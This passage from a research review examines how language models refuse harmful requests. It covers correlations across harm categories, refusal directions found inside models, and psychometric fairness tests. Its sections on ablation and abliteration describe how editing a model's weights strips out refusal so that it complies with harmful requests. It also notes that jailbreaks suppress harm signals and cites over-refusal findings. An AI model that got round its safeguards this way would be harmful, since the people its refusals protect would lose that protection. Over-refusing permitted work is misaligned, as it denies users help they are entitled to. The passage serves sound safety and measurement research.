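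When most configurations refuse nearly everything, a few lenient ones can largely determine the correlations. The lenient ones here were versions of xAI's Grok. The least safe Grok configuration gave unsafe replies 28.1 per cent of the time, while no configuration from the other four families exceeded 11.8 per cent. The eight Grok configurations without reasoning were much less safe than the eight with it.

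Suppose that eight of the 61 configurations are three standard deviations below the other 53 in every category, and that the categories are completely unrelated within each group. With p = 8/61 and D = 3, the correlation between any two categories across the whole pool is

p(1 − p)D² / (1 + p(1 − p)D²) = 0.51

For 18 categories, the first eigenvalue would then be about 19 times the second. A factor analysis would find one dominant dimension, but that dimension would only separate the lenient group from the strict one. Within either group, refusing fraud requests would not help predict refusing weapons requests. The real data are unlikely to be this extreme, but recalculating the ratio without Grok would show how much the dominance depends on that one model family.

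The temperature variants are a less likely explanation for the dominant factor. Zhang and colleagues ran most models at four temperature settings and counted each setting as a separate model. Variants of one model had almost the same estimated safety, differing by 0.044 on average, compared with 0.465 for different models with similar rates of unsafe replies. But copying every model four times would leave the correlations between categories unchanged, so duplication alone can't create a dominant factor.

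The 61 configurations come from only 16 models, so counting each one separately makes the evidence look stronger than it is. It also gives more weight to developers with many variants, and Gemini and Grok supply 40 of the 61. The researchers repeated their analysis with one configuration per model and found almost the same safety ranking, but they did not report a dominance ratio for those 16.

The HarmBench audit also includes near-duplicate models. Its 81 models include Claude Opus 4 with and without extended thinking, two entries for the same version of DeepSeek-R1, and IBM Granite models with and without an additional safety filter. Such pairs can make held-out prediction too easy. If the analysis hides one Claude version's reply to a prompt about malware, the other version's reply may be enough to predict it, and an extra dimension can improve prediction just by recording which models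 are related. This is more of a concern for the statistical models that let any item depend on any dimension than for the three-type model, where the researchers assigned the items in advance.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 open models and found that each family's tendency to refuse or comply stayed stable across generations and sizes. Llama models were conservative, for example, while DeepSeek and Qwen models were more permissive. A pool of 80 models from ten developers may therefore contain closer to ten independent examples of how safety training turns out.

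The range of models probably also matters. Zhang and colleagues tested five families through commercial services, mainly the smaller and cheaper versions. Stewart and colleagues also included small open models and models specialised in finance or medicine. A wider range usually makes a general factor stronger, because the models differ more in overall safety. But weak models may not be able to understand a long scenario or recite a book, which can create differences between request types that would not appear among stronger models.

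*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) calculated eigenvalues for the same exam questions in three pools of models: those from HELM, open models, and both together. Doing the same with harmful prompts would show whether the number of dimensions is a property of the prompts or depends on which models are tested.

### What each result supports

The HarmBench audit gives good reason to report copyright separately from the other prompts. Among the other categories of harm, the correlations are high enough that the result in one helps predict the result in another, so the audit does not show that models lack a general tendency to refuse harmful requests.

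The correlations between refusing different kinds of harm are not high enough to replace testing for each kind. Suppose a model's tendency to refuse fraud is one standard deviation above average. If the tendencies for fraud and weapons follow a normal distribution and correlate at 0.85, there is a 5 per cent chance that the model is below average at refusing weapons requests. If they correlate at 0.65, the chance is 20 per cent. Someone choosing a chatbot for a shop might accept that risk, but refusal of fraud would be a poor basis for deciding that a model won't help with a biological weapon.

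The MultiJail result supports using one score to summarise most of the differences among those 61 configurations, but not the further conclusion by Zhang and colleagues that models refuse different harms "primarily through a shared mechanism". Scores would also rise together if some developers did more of every kind of safety training than others. Evidence for a shared mechanism has to come from experiments on the models' internal workings.

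### An analysis that could decide

Both response matrices are public, so researchers could test most of these explanations without collecting any new replies.

| Suspected cause | Change to the analysis | Expected result if the suspicion is right |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Remove it from HarmBench and split the remaining prompts by harm | Separate dimensions barely improve prediction |
| Lenient models | Remove Grok from MultiJail | The dominance ratio falls sharply |
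| Temperature variants | Keep one configuration per model | The ratio becomes much less certain |
| Number of samples | Use one reply per MultiJail prompt | The ratio falls towards XSafety's 3.31 |
| Criterion | Apply both criteria to both benchmarks | Both benchmarks have a dominant factor, and both gain from extra dimensions |

A fuller test would give both sets of prompts to the same models, from as many unrelated families as possible, with several replies per prompt and the same two judges throughout. Desai and colleagues compared one shared trait with two separate traits for pairs of benchmarks, and the same comparison could be made for pairs of harms. The test could also follow them in calculating confidence intervals by resampling whole model families, which avoids treating closely related models as independent. Their public data cover 31 families and several refusal benchmarks, so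 a first version could start with those data.

The analysis should also check whether the factors depend on any single developer's models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) does this for a personality questionnaire by leaving out each of 17 developer families in turn, refitting the factors and measuring how closely they match the originals. If a separate "cybercrime" factor disappeared whenever Anthropic's models were left out, it would reflect Anthropic's training more than a general pattern in how models refuse.

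The analyst should make predictions for model families that were not used to estimate the item parameters, but needs some replies from each new model to place it on the scale. Without those replies, a trait model has little information about the new model. When Zhang and colleagues held out an entire family, their IRT model reached an AUC of 0.834, while a simple lookup of how often other families refused each prompt in each language reached 0.863.

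The most direct test would be to predict a new model's replies to 50 weapons prompts twice, once from its replies to 50 other weapons prompts and once from its replies to 50 prompts about fraud, harassment and malware that distinguish between models just as well. If the two predictions were equally accurate, and the same held for the other harms, evaluators could treat refusal as a single tendency for practical purposes. If the prediction from weapons prompts were better, the difference would be the accuracy an evaluator loses by not testing weapons separately.

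## Whether "cannot" and "should not" refusals share a cause

Researchers can look for a shared refusal mechanism directly in open-weight models, because anyone can read and change the numbers inside them. Two studies from 2026 compare "cannot" and "should not" refusals inside the same models.

### Finding, adding and removing a refusal direction

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, every token has an *activation*, a list of several thousand numbers that later layers use and modify. One can picture an activation as a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

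Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared the points for harmful and harmless requests. They ran 128 of each through a model, averaged the activations at one layer and one token, and subtracted:

r = (mean for harmful requests) − (mean for harmless requests)

They repeated this for every layer and for each token of the fixed template that follows the user's message, then kept the r that controlled refusal best on a separate set of requests. This is the *refusal direction*. To *steer* a model towards refusing, they added it to the activations x at the layer it came from:

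x′ = x + r

To *ablate* the direction, they removed from every activation whatever part lay along it:

x′ = x − (x · r̂)r̂

Here r̂ is r scaled to a length of 1, and x · r̂ measures how far x extends along r̂. For example, if r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 0), then x · r̂ = 3 and x′ = (3.2, −2.4), which has no component along r̂.

The 13 chat models in the study, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, normally refused almost all of 100 harmful requests and answered 100 harmless ones. Ablation made them comply with many of the harmful requests. Steering made them refuse harmless requests. For example, one model declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

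Arditi and colleagues also made the ablation permanent by editing the model's weights, a method now known as abliteration. The method worked better on some models than others. The edited Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9 per cent of HarmBench requests when it had no system prompt, but only 22.6 per cent when it had its default one.

The single-direction claim comes from this paper, but the claim covers only refusals of harmful requests. The harmful requests were also the ones the models refused, so the direction r could represent harm, refusal or a mixture of the two.

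### Harm and refusal as separate signals

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful requests that a model had accepted and harmless ones it had refused. They compared the model's activations at two tokens. The activations for accepted harmful requests were closer to those for other harmful requests at the last token of the user's instruction, but closer to those for other accepted requests at the last token of the whole prompt, after the template's closing markers. Activations therefore seem to reflect harmfulness first and, a few tokens later, whether the model will refuse.

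The harm and refusal signals point in very different directions. In Llama 2, their *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was about 0.1.

Adding either the harm direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues needed a test in which the two would have opposite effects. After each request, they asked the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it could not. For a harmless request such as making a cake, adding the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

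A reader of the authors' post about *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that a model answering "No" to this question has not declined anything. One of the authors replied that the direction may work in a fairly shallow way, by eliciting words associated with refusal. If so, "cannot" and "should not" refusals could share a direction simply because both tend to begin with "I'm sorry".

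Later work makes the separation between harm and refusal less clear. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while leaving the harm signal largely intact. But *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) cites a finding by Ball and colleagues that effective jailbreaks suppress the harm signal as well. In the paper's own tests of 15 models, monitors based on internal harm signals caught no more than the models' own refusals did at the same false-alarm rate. The link between the two signals also depends on training, since *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that makes them move together.

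### Directions for eleven kinds of request

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) applied Arditi and colleagues' method to eleven categories of request. The four "cannot" categories come from CoCoNot and cover incomplete, indeterminate, unsupported and humanising requests. The other seven are broadly "should not" categories. They include hate speech, help with crimes, unqualified professional advice, and harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. For each category, they computed a direction in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B from 32 prompts that called for noncompliance and 32 harmless ones.

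The typical cosine similarity between two categories was 0.4 to 0.6. Sampling error can't explain the differences, because directions from separate samples of the same category usually had a similarity above 0.95. Averaging the published similarities for Gemma shows that the two sides partly separate:

| Categories compared | Pairs | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Two "should not" categories | 21 | 0.71 |
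| Two "cannot" categories | 6 | 0.64 |
| One of each | 28 | 0.42 |

Some of this reflects where the prompts came from. For ten of the eleven categories, the harmless prompts came from the WildGuardMix dataset, so a direction built from CoCoNot's requests also captures any difference in style between the two datasets. CoCoNot's safety direction is closer to CoCoNot's direction for indeterminate requests (0.72) than to WildGuardMix's safety direction (0.66).

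Steering with any of the directions had much the same effect, although the directions differ. At the highest strength, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92 per cent of harmful prompts and at least 93 per cent of harmless ones. Results were similar on the other two models, except that the direction for incomplete requests had a weaker effect.

Lower strengths are more informative because near-total refusal would hide most differences between directions. At 30 per cent of the maximum strength, Gemma refused 38 to 40 per cent of harmless prompts with the "cannot" directions and 56 to 82 per cent with the "should not" directions. When the strength was doubled, three of the four "cannot" directions made Gemma refuse 66 to 71 per cent of harmless prompts and 95 to 100 per cent of harmful ones. Most of the "should not" directions had already produced about the same rates at the lower strength.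 The trade-off between refusal and over-refusal is roughly the same for both kinds of direction, but the "cannot" directions must be applied more strongly to have the same effect.

The directions change the reasons models give for refusing. With the humanising direction added, Gemma cited inability in every refusal. For example, it responded to a question about stealing from an old lady by saying that it was an AI and not capable of stealing. Llama and Qwen still cited harm most often.

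Removing a direction has less uniform effects. After Joad and colleagues removed a safety direction, the models refused at most 15 per cent of the prompts from SORRY-Bench and WildGuardMix, but typically still refused 30 to 50 per cent of those in the "cannot" categories. They conclude that the "cannot" refusals also depend on other components.

The exceptions weaken that conclusion. For incomplete requests, only 11 per cent of refusals remained after ablation on Llama and 15 per cent on Qwen. Llama also still refused 43 per cent of CoCoNot's safety prompts, so resistance to ablation is not unique to "cannot" refusals. The researchers chose the test prompts based on what Gemma refused, so it is unclear how many Llama and Qwen would have refused without ablation.

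A second test used one pool of prompts for all the directions. The table gives the share of refusals that disappeared after removing a direction built from 64 WildGuardMix prompts.

| Model | "Should not" refusals removed | "Cannot" refusals removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 92.4% | 75.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.5% | 53.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 95.7% | 25.0% |

A direction learned from harmful prompts also removed most of the "cannot" refusals in Qwen, but only a quarter of them in Gemma. So whether the two kinds of refusal appear to share a cause varies even among three models of similar size.

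The result also depends on the prompts used to find the direction. On Gemma, the direction in the table removed 75.8 per cent of all refusals, while one found with a different set of 64 WildGuardMix prompts removed 1.8 per cent. Evidently, a direction can fail to remove a refusal even when that refusal has no separate mechanism.

Joad and colleagues report that a direction built from a mixture of all eleven categories removed 70 to 87 per cent of refusals. That would be good evidence of a common component, but in their detailed results the plain mixtures averaged between 27 and 46 per cent. The 87 per cent, on Qwen, is the result for the WildGuardMix direction. The figures for the other two models are the best of five runs with a mixture restricted to short questions that the models had refused crisply.

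### A shared core of features

Joad and colleagues use a *sparse autoencoder* to explain the common effect of steering. This is a program trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a separate direction and ideally responds to something recognisable, such as requests to transcribe audio.

For each category, the researchers ranked Gemma's 16,384 features by how much more often each was active on refused prompts than on answered ones. At each of three layers, between 878 and 893 features were in the top 1,000 for all eleven categories. The researchers call these the shared core. The rest form a long tail of features specific to a style or subject, such as terse expressions of confusion or legal disclaimers. On this account, each refusal direction is a different mixture of mostly the same features, so adding any of these directions activates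 the core.

The shared core may be smaller than it appears. A sparse autoencoder activates few features at a time, so a list of 1,000 could well include many that barely distinguish refused from answered prompts, and these might appear on every list for reasons unrelated to refusal. The researchers steered with only the top ten features for each category, and the overlap between those lists would be a stricter test. A shared feature may also have more than one meaning. GPT-4 labelled one as requests for harmful public messages when given examples from all the datasets, but as requests for an unsupported medium when given examples from CoCoNot.

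The angles between directions don't show how many mechanisms there are. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) show that two directions at right angles can interfere with each other when a researcher alters one of them. Using a stricter criterion of independence, they found several independent directions even within refusals of harmful requests. So finding more than one direction doesn't by itself show that "cannot" and "should not" refusals have different causes.

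A direction can also be weak because the model rarely refused the prompts used to compute it. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) computed refusal directions for several languages in Qwen2.5-14B. Ablating the English direction raised compliance with harmful requests in Belarusian from 24 to 99 per cent. In Bashkir and Tajik, the model already complied with around 90 per cent of harmful requests, and ablating the directions computed from those languages had little reliable effect on refusals in any language. A study of abstention has the same problem if its models usually guess instead of abstaining.

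### Questions that differ only in the reason

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, dealt with differences in topic and style by writing prompts in matched sets of four. An example from their instructions for generating controls asks how to find a phone number:

| | Should refuse | Should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A character in a novel | The Library of Congress |
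| Safety | A named woman in the user's apartment building | The building's management office |

They began with 600 pairs of knowledge and safety questions, wrote controls for the best ones, and kept the 213 sets in which all six test models refused and answered as intended. The models were Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, plus a version of each with extra training in both kinds of refusal.

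Son and colleagues subtracted the activations for the knowledge controls from those for the knowledge refusals to get a knowledge direction, and got a safety direction in the same way. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79, depending on the model, at the layer where they were most similar. For Gemma 2 9B it was 0.71, compared with an average of 0.42 between "cannot" and "should not" categories in the eleven-category study. Matching the prompts probably explains part of the difference, and choosing the most similar layer may also contribute.

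They also split each direction into a shared part, which lies along the line midway between the two directions, and a remainder at right angles to that line. The shared part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95, where the full direction has length 1. This adds no evidence beyond the similarity, because the length can be calculated from it. If the similarity is c, the shared part has length √((1 + c)/2), so even two directions at right angles would score 0.71.

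Son and colleagues then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that use the activations to tell refused prompts from their controls. They could then test whether a probe trained on one kind of refusal also recognised the other. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knowledge | 0.95 to 0.96 |
| Safety | Safety | 0.82 to 0.86 |
| Safety | Knowledge | 0.80 to 0.86 |
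| Knowledge | Safety | 0.58 to 0.63 |

The same asymmetry appeared in two newer models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B, and in a separate set of 125 prompts based on XSTest. Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals rely more on the shared component, while knowledge refusals also depend on something specific to them.

The prompts suggest two simpler explanations. Knowledge questions usually named something fictional or unverifiable, while their controls named something real. A probe could separate them almost perfectly by detecting unfamiliar names, which wouldn't help with the safety questions. The knowledge questions also covered topics such as stalking, malware and forged documents. A question about tracking someone may seem suspicious to a model even if the target doesn't exist. The safety probe would then succeed on knowledge questions by detecting harm. Matched questions on plainly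 innocent topics, such as the plot of a nonexistent novel, would help rule out the second explanation.

### Commit, then specify

Son and colleagues describe refusal as "commit, then specify". The model first commits to refusing, through a component shared by "cannot" and "should not" refusals, and its last few layers then add the reason.

To support this order, the researchers measured the part of the knowledge direction that the safety direction lacks. Knowledge and safety refusals both scored close to zero on this part through most of the network, then moved apart sharply in the final layers. The researchers also translated the directions into the words they promote or suppress. The shared direction promoted "sorry" and "regret" and suppressed "yes" and "sure". The difference between the knowledge and safety directions separated words like "presently" from words like "illegal" and "privacy".

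Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that a model has a reason to refuse before it decides to. They found the harm signal at the end of the user's instruction, whereas Son and colleagues looked only at the final token of the prompt. A model could recognise harm or missing knowledge while reading the request, commit to refusing at the end of the prompt, and only then prepare to state the reason. In that case, "specify" would describe how the model explains its refusal, not what caused it. The probe results fit this reading, since the asymmetry between the two kinds of refusal was already present in early layers.

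Steering gave some behavioural support. Adding either direction to the control prompts made the models refuse more often. The effect was strong in Llama, moderate in Qwen and weak in Gemma. Adding just the part specific to knowledge or safety changed the reason the model gave, although the paper illustrates this with only one matched pair of prompts. The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so these tests can't distinguish a shared decision to decline from a shared way of wording refusals.

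An experiment could remove the apologetic wording from refusals by telling the model to write "blue" whenever it would decline and to answer normally otherwise. If ablating the shared direction stopped the model from writing "blue" for both "cannot" and "should not" requests, the direction would represent more than apologetic wording.

### Training one kind of refusal and measuring the other

The extra training in Son and colleagues' study also bears on the within-model question, whether one model's refusals of different kinds rise and fall together. Some versions received only safety training, which taught them to refuse unsafe requests and answer harmless ones. This changed their replies to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with known answers:

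| Model | Refused | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 17.2% → 32.3% | 63.1% → 48.5% | 19.8% → 19.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.5% → 40.0% | 45.3% → 39.5% | 30.3% → 20.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.2% → 41.9% | 68.2% → 45.5% | 19.6% → 12.6% |

All three models declined more trivia questions after safety training, but they didn't necessarily become better at recognising what they didn't know. Almost all of Llama's extra refusals replaced correct answers. Gemma lost about three correct answers for every wrong one it avoided. Only Qwen's extra refusals replaced more wrong answers than correct ones. Safety training seems mainly to have lowered the threshold for declining rather than improved discrimination.

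Conversely, knowledge training raised refusals of AdvBench's harmful requests by 10 to 13 percentage points in every model family. These scores may be unreliable, though. Reportedly, the original Llama refused only 21 per cent of AdvBench's blatant requests but 100 per cent of XSTest's unsafe ones, and the original Gemma refused more of XSTest's harmless prompts than of its harmful ones. There was also no comparison version given the same amount of training on data without refusals, so it is unclear how much any further training would change these rates.

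The order of training had a large effect. When knowledge training came first and safety training second, Llama refused 15 per cent of XSTest's harmless prompts. In the opposite order it refused 75 per cent, and its MMLU score fell from 62 to 47 per cent. The other two model families showed the same pattern. Son and colleagues suggest that starting with safety suppresses responses in general, before knowledge training can make refusal more selective. But knowledge training alone had raised Llama's refusals of harmless prompts from 26 to 60 per cent. Safety training included practice at answering harmless requests, so it may simply have reversed this increase when it came last.

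### Whether models that refuse harm also abstain well

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of abstention. It covers 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including false premises, outdated facts and missing details. In one, the user wants to know how much of a drug to give a dog but doesn't mention the dog's weight, which the dose depends on. An LLM judge counts a reply as abstaining if it avoids a direct answer, for instance by expressing uncertainty or asking for clarification, so the measure is broader than outright refusal. The judge was right on 88 per cent of a hand-labelled sample.

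How well the 20 models abstained, all of them from 2025 or earlier, depended heavily on the dataset. They were nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers but almost never abstained on MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing context. No model was consistently best, and larger Llama models abstained hardly any better than smaller ones. Models that answered more questions correctly were better at abstaining on incomplete maths problems but worse at abstaining on questions about recent events. Abstention may therefore be several tendencies, which makes a strong general correlation with refusing harmful requests less likely.

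Kirichenko and colleagues excluded refusals based on safety, policy or copyright, so their results can't show whether models that abstain well also refuse harmful requests well. The nearest evidence is the eight-benchmark study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, in which strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness. This is only weak evidence against a common trait, because the truthfulness factor was not designed to measure abstention.

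Reasoning provides another indirect comparison. Two models with additional training in reasoning abstained 24 per cent less, on average, than the models they were built from. They often expressed uncertainty while reasoning but then gave a definite answer. The effect of reasoning on harmful refusal seems less consistent. Grok was much safer with reasoning on in Zhang and colleagues' MultiJail study, while the five models tested on OR-Bench refused slightly fewer harmful requests with reasoning on. Since these studies used different models, they are only weak evidence that the two kinds of refusal can change independently.

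Abstention resembles the refusal of harmful requests in that a model can recognise a reason to decline and still fail to do so. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally register that a problem has no solution but often fail to say so. Zhao and colleagues found a similar gap in harmful requests that models recognised as harmful but accepted anyway. Neither result shows whether the same step fails in both cases.

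### From one model to many

A shared step that turns recognised problems into refusals need not make the two kinds of refusal correlate across models, as the earlier example of one switch with two detectors showed. How strongly they correlate depends on how much the step varies. Suppose that a model's tendencies to refuse are

harmful refusal = s + h

abstention = s + k

where s is the strength of the shared step, h is how readily the model detects harm, and k is how readily it detects missing knowledge. If s, h and k are unrelated across models, and h and k vary equally, the correlation between the two kinds of refusal is

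Var(s) / (Var(s) + Var(h))

If the variance of h is four times that of s, the correlation is only 0.2. If s is equally strong in every model, the correlation is zero. Internal experiments on one model can establish that s exists, but measuring how much it varies requires comparing many models.

The two detectors may not be the only influences on the shared step. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) argues that a model's persona also acts before the refusal direction does. If so, persona-based refusals might share the same last step, and the persona could also change how readily a model refuses harmful requests. Nobody has yet run a comparable matched test on operator policies, the fourth reason for refusing.

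It is also uncertain whether these mechanisms exist in the strongest models. The eleven-category study used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the matched study used none larger than 12 billion. Joad and colleagues make no claim about models above 70 billion, which may have more redundant ways of refusing. Arditi and colleagues studied models of up to 72 billion, but only their refusal of harmful requests. Frontier models also reason at length before they reply and often give partial answers, so whether they refuse may not be settled at a single point at the end of the prompt.

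Abliterated models, which have been edited to stop refusing harmful requests, offer a fairly easy way to connect the internal and behavioural evidence, because many already exist alongside their originals. An evaluator could give both versions AbstentionBench's answerable and unanswerable questions to see whether the edit also makes the model guess more. If it did in many unrelated model families, that would indicate that the two kinds of refusal commonly share a step in language models. The evaluator could then use the original models to measure the missing correlation between refusing harmful requests and abstaining, and so estimate how much the shared step contributes to differences between models.

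## Testing whether scores mean the same for different models

Even if refusing harmful requests were a single trait, two models with the same score might not be equally strict. For example, a search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" undercounts refusals by models that seldom apologise, so these models must be stricter to reach the same score. A fair comparison requires measurement invariance, which means that equally strict models get the same score on average.

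### Four levels of invariance

The psychometrician William Meredith published the standard definition in 1993, and Sühr and colleagues apply it to language models. For a score x, a trait θ and a group g, such as one developer's models, it requires

F(x | θ, g) = F(x | θ)

where F gives the probability of scoring x or lower. Once we know a model's position on the trait, knowing who built it shouldn't help us predict its score. This is a stronger condition than equal expected scores, because the scores must also spread out equally around the expected value.

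Researchers usually test the condition in stages. They fit the factor model, x = ν + λθ + ε, to each group and check which parts are equal across groups. Each level in the table includes the requirements of the levels above it.

| Level | What must be equal | What one may compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which benchmarks depend on which factors | The structure of the trait, but no scores |
| Metric | The loadings λ | Differences within each group, such as how much extra safety training raises the trait |
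| Scalar, or strong | The intercepts ν | Average positions on the trait across groups |
| Strict | The variance of the errors ε | The spread of scores as well as their averages |

If the loadings differ, a gap in scores between two developers' models doesn't correspond to a fixed difference in the trait. Suppose a benchmark has an intercept of 60 for both developers, but a loading of 10 for A's models and 5 for B's. At a trait level of θ = 1, A's models score 70 and B's score 65. At θ = −1, A's score 50 and B's score 55. So A's models look safer than B's when both are strict and less safe when both are lenient, even though the models in each comparison have the same trait level.

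A shifted intercept is simpler and probably more common. Suppose every model is at θ = 1 and takes four benchmarks, each with an intercept of 60 and a loading of 10. But on the fourth, a phrase search misses some of B's refusals, which lowers B's intercept there to 52. A's models average 70 on every benchmark. B's average 70 on the first three and 62 on the fourth, so their overall mean is 68. An analyst who assumed equal intercepts would place B's models 0.2 units lower, even though the trait is the same in both groups. If the analyst had only the fourth benchmark, the error would be 0.8 units, with no other benchmark to check against.

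Sühr and colleagues argue that we can't assume invariance between language models, because developers fine-tune them on different data. They point out that training a model on legal questions would raise its MMLU score, but it would be absurd to say this raised its general intelligence. Training on a refusal benchmark's published prompts could distort a model's refusal scores in the same way.

### Matching models before comparing them

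For single items, the corresponding problem is *differential item functioning* (DIF). An item has DIF if models from different groups have different chances of passing it despite being at the same level of the trait. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, distinguish DIF from *impact*, a real difference between the groups in the trait. If one developer's models pass more items than another's because they are stricter, that is impact, and every item may still be free of DIF.

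In the IRT equation, an item can differ between groups in its difficulty b, which plays the role of the intercept, or in its discrimination a. If only difficulty differs, the item favours the same group at every level of the trait, θ. If discrimination differs, the gap between groups changes with θ and may reverse.

The Mantel–Haenszel test mainly detects gaps of the first kind. The analyst sorts the models into bands by their estimated tendency to refuse, then compares the two developers' models within each band. The table gives invented results on one item for 21 models from developer A and 11 from developer B.

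| Band | A passed | A failed | B passed | B failed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Middle | 8 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6.0 |
| High | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |

In the middle band, the odds of passing are 8 to 2 for A's models and 2 to 3 for B's, so A's odds are six times as high. To pool the bands, the test calculates

Σ(A passed × B failed / N) / Σ(A failed × B passed / N)

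where N is the number of models in the band. Here that is

(4/8 + 24/15 + 5/9) / (3/8 + 4/15 + 2/9) = 2.66 / 0.86 = 3.1

A ratio of 1 would mean that the item favoured neither group. The pooled ratio of 3.1 is weak evidence of DIF because there are so few models. Without DIF, about 13 of A's models would pass on average, and 15 did. Even if all the models were independent, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

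### OpenAI and Anthropic on HarmBench

Stewart and colleagues applied the test to HarmBench, comparing 21 models from OpenAI with 11 from Anthropic, the same group sizes as in the example. These were the only developers with at least eight models in the data; Meta had seven. They also compared 48 closed models with 33 open ones.

An ordinary 5 per cent cutoff would produce about 20 false alarms among 398 items. The researchers therefore simulated 5,000 datasets without DIF and recorded the largest item difference in each. Under the resulting *family-wise* cutoff, an item was flagged only if its difference exceeded 95 per cent of those maxima. The table gives the counts for both cutoffs. In the rows for response type, the models compared were at similar levels on the relevant type of item (standard, contextual or copyright), and the counts are totals over the three types.

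| Groups | Models matched on | Items past the family-wise cutoff | Items past an ordinary 5% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Single score | 13 | 94 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Score for the response type | 1 | 50 |
| Closed and open | Single score | 0 | 41 |
| Closed and open | Score for the response type | 0 | 37 |

The two comparisons show why DIF should be distinguished from impact. Closed models passed 77.6 per cent of items on average and open models 50.7 per cent. Once the test allowed for this overall difference, no item met the family-wise cutoff for DIF, so the open models seem to do worse on HarmBench generally. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had almost the same average, 86.6 and 88.9 per cent, but 13 items favoured one developer or the other.

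A single score can produce such flags when it combines several tendencies. Suppose one developer's models refuse all the copyright requests and 80 per cent of the others, while another's refuse 70 per cent of the copyright requests and 90 per cent of the others. Both refuse about 85 per cent of HarmBench overall, so the test matches them as equally strict and flags the copyright items as favouring the first developer, even if each item works identically for models with the same reluctance to reproduce copyrighted text. Matching on a copyright score would remove these flags, which fits the drop from 13 to 1.

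But narrower matching can also hide real differences. Suppose Anthropic had trained its models on HarmBench's 67 cybercrime prompts but not on other cybercrime requests. Its models would pass more of the 67, which would raise the cybercrime scores calculated from them. The test would then match them with models that are stricter about cybercrime in general, and no item would look unusual. In the extreme case, matching models on their result for a single item would guarantee that the item showed no DIF. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge this problem and don't conclude that the developers' models are alike.

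After matching by response type, 50 items still exceeded the ordinary cutoff, two and a half times as many as chance alone would produce, which is another reason for doubt. When the researchers matched by category of harm instead, two cybercrime items exceeded even the stricter family-wise cutoff. A second method, which replaced the bands with a logistic regression on the estimated trait, flagged four items. Neither method was designed to find items that favour one developer among lenient models and the other among strict ones.

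The best check would be to compare models from the two developers that score equally well on new cybercrime prompts that neither developer could have used in training. If Anthropic's models still did better on HarmBench's cybercrime items, the published prompts would be giving them an advantage.

### Anchor items

Those new prompts would serve as *anchors*, items that the analyst assumes work the same way for every group. Without some such assumption, the analyst can't separate DIF from impact. If developer B's models have log-odds of passing that are 0.8 higher on every item, the models could be stricter by 0.8 or every item could be easier for them by that amount, and the responses would be the same either way.

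Wallin and Huang give an example with five Rasch items. Relative to another group at the same trait level, the focal group's log-odds of passing are higher by

0, 0, 0, 0.6, 0.8

The first three items are fair and the last two favour the focal group. If an analyst wrongly chooses the fifth item as the anchor, its difference becomes zero by definition. The focal group's average on the trait then goes up by 0.8, and the apparent DIF becomes

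−0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2, 0

Three fair items now look biased against the focal group, the most biased item looks fair, and the group looks stricter than it is. Both versions fit the data equally well, so no test of fit could detect the mistake. The data determine only the differences between items. In both versions, the fourth item favours the focal group by 0.6 more than the first does, but we can't tell from the data which of the two is biased.

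If nobody knows which items are fair, one can assume that most are. In this example, the median of the five differences is zero, so choosing the scale that makes the median zero gives the right answer. If a third item favoured the focal group by 0.6, the median would be 0.6, and the two remaining fair items would look biased against that group. It is a serious possibility that most items in a published safety benchmark are unfair, because a developer could train on all the prompts at once.

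### The same prompts in ten languages

Zhang and colleagues compared languages instead of developers. Every configuration answered the same MultiJail prompts in all ten languages, so the test-takers were identical across groups. The model for the probability of a safe reply is

P = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

| Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α | How sharply the prompt separates safer from less safe configurations |
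| θ | The configuration's general safety, with English as the reference |
| δ | How much safer the configuration is in this language than in English |
| β | The prompt's difficulty in English |
| γ | The extra difficulty of the language, for all prompts |
| τ | The extra difficulty of this particular prompt in this language |

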